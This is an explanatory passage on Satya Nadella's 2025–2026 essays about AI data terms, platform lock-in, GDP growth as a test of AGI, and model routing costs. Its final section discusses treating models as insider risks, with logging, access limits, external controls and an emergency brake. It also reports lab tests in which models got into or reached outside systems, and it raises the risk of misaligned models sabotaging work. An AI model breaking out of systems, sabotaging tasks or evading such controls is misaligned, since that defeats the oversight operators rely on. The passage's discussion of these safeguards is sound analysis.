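The insurer's exposure depends on its contract, and many business contracts already forbid AI suppliers to train on customers' data, which is what Nadella fears most. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. Anthropic's Claude models can connect to customer records held by the software company HubSpot. According to the documentation for that connection, cited by PPC Land, Anthropic doesn't train on the data except in specific cases, such as when customers choose to give feedback or join a training programme. Reddit's advertising terms of August 2025 also commit its AI suppliers not to train on advertisers' materials.

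Under terms like these, a provider would not normally use an adjuster's corrections to train its next model. Nadella's description of the "status quo" is therefore too broad, at least for companies that buy business versions of these products and read the terms.

Some risk remains because the feedback covered by the exception can contain the corrections he is worried about. Staff who use personal accounts may also be under different terms. Terms can change, too. In July 2026 HubSpot withdrew new terms after four days, when customers questioned how its AI training setting interacted with another setting that fed a shared commercial dataset. The complaint about distillation also still applies, because a promise not to train on the insurer's data doesn't give the insurer the right to train on the model's outputs.

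It is also unclear how much valuable knowledge leaks. PPC Land notes that Nadella cites no research measuring it. Using the economist Friedrich Hayek's terms, he describes a company's knowledge as knowledge of particular circumstances "that no one else can hold", but a provider can't take knowledge that no one else can hold. The knowledge at risk is general enough to help other insurers but not yet public.

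When Nadella says that "what you create should belong to you", he means the company by "you". But the adjusters make the corrections, and the insurer's token capital is largely their expertise in a form the insurer keeps when they leave. In June he insisted that people become more valuable as token capital grows, though he also allowed that a company can offload "a task, or even a job". An insurer whose system had learned from 20 adjusters might decide it needed only five. e-Literate's *Satya Nadella's Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)* (2026), a sympathetic reading that calls the June essay "deep and subtle", still finds it in tension with the idea of keeping humans in the lead.

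### The case that the essays are a sales pitch

Nadella's July essay on X had 3 million views by late on the day he posted it and 6.2 million on 13 July. His June essay had more than 65 million, according to SmarterX's undated article *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Your AI Edge Is Humans Plus AI*. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read either essay in full.

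Many readers of the essays noticed that Microsoft sells what Nadella recommends. Redmond Channel Partner (2026), a trade publication for Microsoft resellers, called the June essay's opening line "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future". At Build, its developer conference earlier that month, Microsoft had already talked about giving every business its own "hill climbing machine", according to its page *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special* (2026). Battelle Media (2026) noted that Microsoft had used the same phrase for the business AI models it had just announced. Two days after the essay, Microsoft's *Achieving success with AI* (2026) presented a set of products for amplifying an organisation's intelligence. Microsoft had also just lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, which gave it a reason to tell customers that the choice of model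 mattered less than the system around it.

A more serious objection is that Microsoft could become the dependency that Nadella warns about. His test is whether a company can replace the model without losing what it has learned, and the insurer should apply the same test to the platform. If it keeps its evals, case records, knowledge base and staff permissions in Microsoft's cloud, it could change models in an afternoon, but leaving Microsoft might take years. The better the learning loop worked, the more the insurer would lose by leaving. Microsoft would collect a fee whichever model maker won the insurer's business.

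Independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) described this risk on 5 June, before either X essay appeared. They wrote that Microsoft's AI platform could speed up deployment and make systems easier to connect, but with "reduced flexibility and long-term dependency on Microsoft". Microsoft's June post promises that its system for managing AI spending works across clouds and model providers without locking customers in, but that system is only one part of the platform.

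A commercial motive doesn't make Nadella wrong. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* accuses him of "selling the fix" but concludes that without the pitch "the core point still holds". His interests are also more mixed than the critics suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, calls the July essay "a bit self-serving" but also somewhat surprising, because Microsoft has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If customers took his advice and bargained harder with those companies, Microsoft's stakes in them could lose value.

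Nolan also reports that several other executives and venture capitalists had raised the same concern in the preceding weeks. One was Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, whom Nadella quotes in the July essay. Karp said that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers, but he sells a competing remedy, so his support adds little evidence. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, agreed with Karp and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had become a duopoly that left businesses with too little leverage.

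Events give better support to at least one of the five safeguards, Nadella's advice on choice. The US government had recently blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models, and Nolan writes that this made companies think about using more than one supplier. A business that had followed Nadella's advice would have had a second model ready. Some companies were also moving to open-weight models, which accounted for 29% of traffic through the AI gateway run by Vercel, a cloud company.

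Open-weight models also let a company follow most of Nadella's advice without buying anything from Microsoft. The insurer could run one on its own machines, store its evals and corrections as ordinary files, and keep a copy of any model it trained. That would take engineers whom a small insurer may not have, and many companies will therefore pay for a platform instead. They would need a contract that lets them take everything when they leave, including trained models, in a form that another platform can run. Nadella's July essay doesn't commit Microsoft to offering such a contract, and PPC Land notes that it changed none of the company's terms of service.

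## Economic growth as the test of AGI

Nadella has proposed judging AI by economic statistics, where gains should eventually appear if AI spreads through the economy as he hopes. His best-known statement of this test comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Satya Nadella* in February 2025. He said that AI companies claiming to have reached AGI were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

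Patel also shared the idea on X, in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. Nadella doesn't appear to have posted it from his own account.

### The 10% figure

Nadella has been imprecise about the numbers. He also mentioned 7% to Patel, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. Later in 2025, at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona, he said AGI would have arrived when "the developed world is growing at 10%". GeekWire (2025), which reported the remark, noted that the US economy had grown 2.8% in 2024. Nadella also mistakenly told Patel that developed countries grow by about 2% a year and that inflation cuts this to zero. The usual growth figures, including the 2.8%, are already adjusted for inflation.

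Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal over time:

| Annual growth | Years for the economy to double | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 times |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 7 | 10.8 times |

Nadella said at Madrona that 10% may have been the peak growth rate of the Industrial Revolution, but economic historians put Britain's growth in that period at roughly 1% to 3% a year. The developed world as a whole has never sustained 10% growth. The countries that have kept it up for a decade or more, such as Japan in the 1960s and China after 1980, were mostly catching up with richer ones.

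Patel asked why, if Nadella took this possibility seriously, Microsoft was spending only $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year instead of $800 billion. Growth of 10% would add $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that a company can "go off the rails completely" by believing its own hype. So he watched what customers paid to run models, and wanted evidence that past investment was meeting present demand before he invested more. Microsoft's AI revenue was then $13 billion a year. He expected other companies to build too much, and looked forward to leasing their spare capacity cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

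Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years. It needs $20 billion a year to recover the money, before paying for electricity and staff, and customers will keep paying that much only if AI is worth at least that to them. That is 0.2% of the $10 trillion that Patel mentioned. An investment of $1 trillion on the same terms would need $200 billion a year, or 2%. AI could therefore repay its investors without bringing growth anywhere near 10%, so Nadella's test is much harder to meet than recovering the investment.

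The test also suited Microsoft because the contract then in force let OpenAI's board declare AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* pointed to another interest Microsoft had, since Azure's growth depends on companies in every industry adopting AI.

Gizmodo took Nadella to mean that AGI would not happen, which goes further than he did. When Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labour, Nadella objected that cognitive labour keeps changing. An AI agent might sort his email, leaving him to review the drafts that matter. It might learn to do that too, he said, but then "there will be a third thing". Patel replied that horses still had some uses after the car arrived, but nobody employed millions of them. Nadella answered that people have valued this narrow kind of work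 for only about 200 years. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why AI would be worse than people at whatever they come to value next.

### The Two Frontiers of Intelligence

On 6 December 2026 Nadella published a written version of the argument, *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), on his site and on LinkedIn. It distinguishes the frontier of building intelligence (what the best models can do) from the frontier of building with it (what people can achieve with AI and at what cost). He argues that pursuing only the first is like building a "railroad to nowhere", because "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it."

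He takes his method from a 1961 paper by the economist George Stigler on how long a buyer should search for a better price. Stigler's rule is to keep searching until the next search would cost more than it is likely to save. If sellers' prices for a fridge are spread evenly between $800 and $1,000, the lowest of *n* quotes averages $800 + $200 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is $900 for one quote, $867 for two, $850 for three and $840 for four. If each quote takes $12 worth of the buyer's time, the third is worth getting because it saves about $17, but the fourth is not because it saves only $10. If prices ranged from $600 to $1,000, the buyer should get five quotes. Searching is most worthwhile when prices vary widely or the purchase is large.

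Nadella thinks companies should buy intelligence by asking "how much intelligence the task is worth". He calls the best result available at each cost the cost-to-outcome frontier. A company can advance along it by using decision engines, small models that choose from a fixed list of options in milliseconds and cost far less to run than a large language model. Microsoft and its customers also use them to decide when to call a larger model, which Nadella calls routing by difficulty. Frontier models get the hard cases, and small models get the routine ones.

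The figures in this example are invented. The home insurer discussed earlier handles 9,000 routine claims and 1,000 disputed ones a month. A small model costs $0.01 per claim and gets 1% of routine claims and 15% of disputed ones wrong. A frontier model costs $2 per claim and gets 0.8% of routine claims and 5% of disputed ones wrong. A mistake costs the insurer $100 on a routine claim and $1,000 on a disputed one.

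| | Cost of models | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for everything | $100 | $159,000 | $159,100 |
| Frontier model for everything | $20,000 | $57,200 | $77,200 |
| Small model for routine claims, frontier model for disputed ones | $2,090 | $59,000 | $61,090 |

For an extra $1.99 per claim, the frontier model prevents an average of $0.20 in mistakes on routine claims and $100 on disputed ones. Routing is therefore better, but only if the insurer can tell the two kinds apart before deciding them. If the router sent more than about 164 of the 1,000 disputed claims to the small model, the insurer would do better to use the frontier model for every claim. A small router may miss disputed claims that look routine.

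Falling prices also weaken the case for routing. If the frontier model cost $0.20 per claim, using it even for routine claims would be slightly cheaper overall. The price would fall to that level in about eight months at the rate Demirer and colleagues measured for a model of fixed quality.

Nadella's main real example is Unilever, which worked with Microsoft on a system for processing trade claims, typically retailers' requests for money that a supplier owes them for promotions. Unilever started with a frontier model, built a benchmark and collected records of how the system handled claims. It then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on that benchmark "at a fraction of the cost". Nadella gives no figures for accuracy or savings. Unlike the public benchmarks he criticised in 2025, Unilever's uses the company's own work, but tuning a model against a single test can still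 produce one that is mainly good at that test.

He also cites GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models and had just ranked first in an independent index of coding agents. He writes that models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work. If so, better models would do little for growth until companies change how they work. He expects the larger gains to come when companies redesign jobs they had organised around the limits of people's time and attention.

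Estrada (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business*, recommended the essay to finance chiefs who need to show returns on AI spending. She quoted Nadella's prediction that, as intelligence gets cheaper, "work that was never worth doing starts to pay for itself". Like his Jevons post, this prediction assumes that demand is elastic. Estrada noted, as critics of the earlier essays had, that the advice suits what Microsoft sells. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, made the same point but still found the argument strong. The advice also suits Microsoft because a customer who believes that today's models are good enough has less reason to leave for whichever company has the best one.

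### Growth and capability in 2026

In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers posed in 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Productivity showed no similar jump. Output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range for the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, November 2026). GDP grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in that quarter, but Axios attributed the latest upward revision partly to business investment in AI (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*,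 November 2026). A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not customers ever use it. Nadella had allowed for this when he told Patel that growth "can't just be supply-side".

By his standard, then, AGI has not arrived. But the figures can't show whether the models lack the ability to do most cognitive work or whether companies have yet to use the ability they have. Companies could take years to use it if, as Nadella argued at Davos, they first have to reorganise their work. He had told Patel, for example, that companies once made forecasts by fax and memo, and that email and spreadsheets helped only after people changed the whole process. He also thinks nobody can deploy powerful AI unless some person accepts legal responsibility for it, which, like reorganising work, has little to do with how capable the model is.

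A rough calculation shows how quickly AI would have to be adopted to pass the growth test. If AI took over 40% of all work within ten years, and people moved to the remaining 60% but were no more productive there than before, output would rise by two-thirds, or about 5.2% a year. With the usual 2% added, growth would be a little over 7%. For growth to average 10% over the decade, AI would have to take over about 53% of all work, including physical work. A smaller share could be enough if AI also sped up scientific research or helped people with the tasks they kept. Even so, a system that met the definition of AGI could fail the growth test for many years.

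GDP also doesn't directly measure whether people are better off. If a free chatbot answers a tax question that someone would have paid an accountant to answer, that person is better off, but GDP may fall. A family that replaces a laptop ruined by a cyberattack adds to GDP but is worse off. Nor does GDP measure who receives the income, as Nadella's comparison with globalisation implied.

That last gap has become more important to him. In November 2026 he told reporters that he was "AGI-pilled" about the economy, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He meant that he now takes seriously how AGI could change the economy. He feared that one model could learn every company's business until only one firm was left, and said of a world with capital and no labour, "that's not an economy". Such a world might still grow at 10% a year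 or more, and so pass his test for AGI, even though it is the outcome he most wants to avoid.

The most serious objection is that AI can gain dangerous abilities before it speeds up economic growth. At The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella said that attackers now exploit software flaws as soon as they come to light, so companies install fixes without the week of testing that a critical bank system used to get. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his view that AI lets anyone run the equivalent of a persistent attacker, which only states used to have. Productivity was growing at an ordinary rate while this happened, so a government that waited for 10% growth before treating AI as powerful would have missed it.

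The case against benchmarks is still good. Developers can train models on questions like those in a test, and a high score doesn't prove that a hospital or a factory can use the model. Official statisticians calculate GDP, and an AI company can't raise it by choosing a test that suits its model. But GDP can mislead in other ways. Ireland's rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. Growth is a sensible measure of whether AI has made societies richer, but a poor measure of what AI can do, which is how Nadella used it at Madrona.

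### Alignment, insider risk and the White House accord

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend. In the 2025 interview Nadella described it as partly a scientific and partly an engineering problem, and said that Microsoft set aside computing power for it. But he thought the law would limit AI first. He said that AI escaping human control might be a real problem, but that before that "the real problem will be in the courts", because no society would let a person blame harm on an AI.

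Nadella sounded more worried by the autumn of 2026. On 10 October he posted a long essay on X, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), recommending that companies treat every frontier model like an employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He says companies should give each model an identity, limit what it can reach, log what it does and keep those controls outside the model, where it can't alter them. He warns that using models to watch other models can produce "nested black boxes". Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the post, including the brake.

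The post sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and applies to well-behaved models as well as misaligned ones. Nadella addressed alignment later that month on the podcast 20VC, when host Harry Stebbings asked what he had changed his mind about in the past year. He said he had assumed that alignment would resolve itself as models became more capable. The models had improved as he expected, but the problem remained, and he now thought it might be harder and of a different kind. This account comes from IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in Business Insider. At DealBook he said that if alignment doesn't happen, "we are in a world of hurt", and called for a ban on models whose reasoning people can't read.

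In the December essay, he gave the insider risk as another reason to use small models, because a company that automates a routine task with an extraordinarily capable but misaligned model takes on unnecessary danger. That is reasonable for routine work, but routing by difficulty sends the high-stakes cases to the most capable models. The models he trusts least would then handle the decisions where a mistake or sabotage could do the most harm, and the controls in his October post would matter most for those decisions.

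He also wrote that he was glad of the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Nadella attended the lunch where the companies agreed to it, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, according to The Next Web's *'This is a start'* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) lists four layers of control that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord also asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models got into or reached outside systems. The accord creates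 no legal requirements, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

Constantin (2026) mentions both the praise and the fact that Microsoft did not sign in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. Microsoft has presented its own frontier models since June, so the accord's four layers would apply to it as much as to the six companies that signed. Microsoft may already have similar controls, but it has not promised an outside audit of them, as the signatories have.
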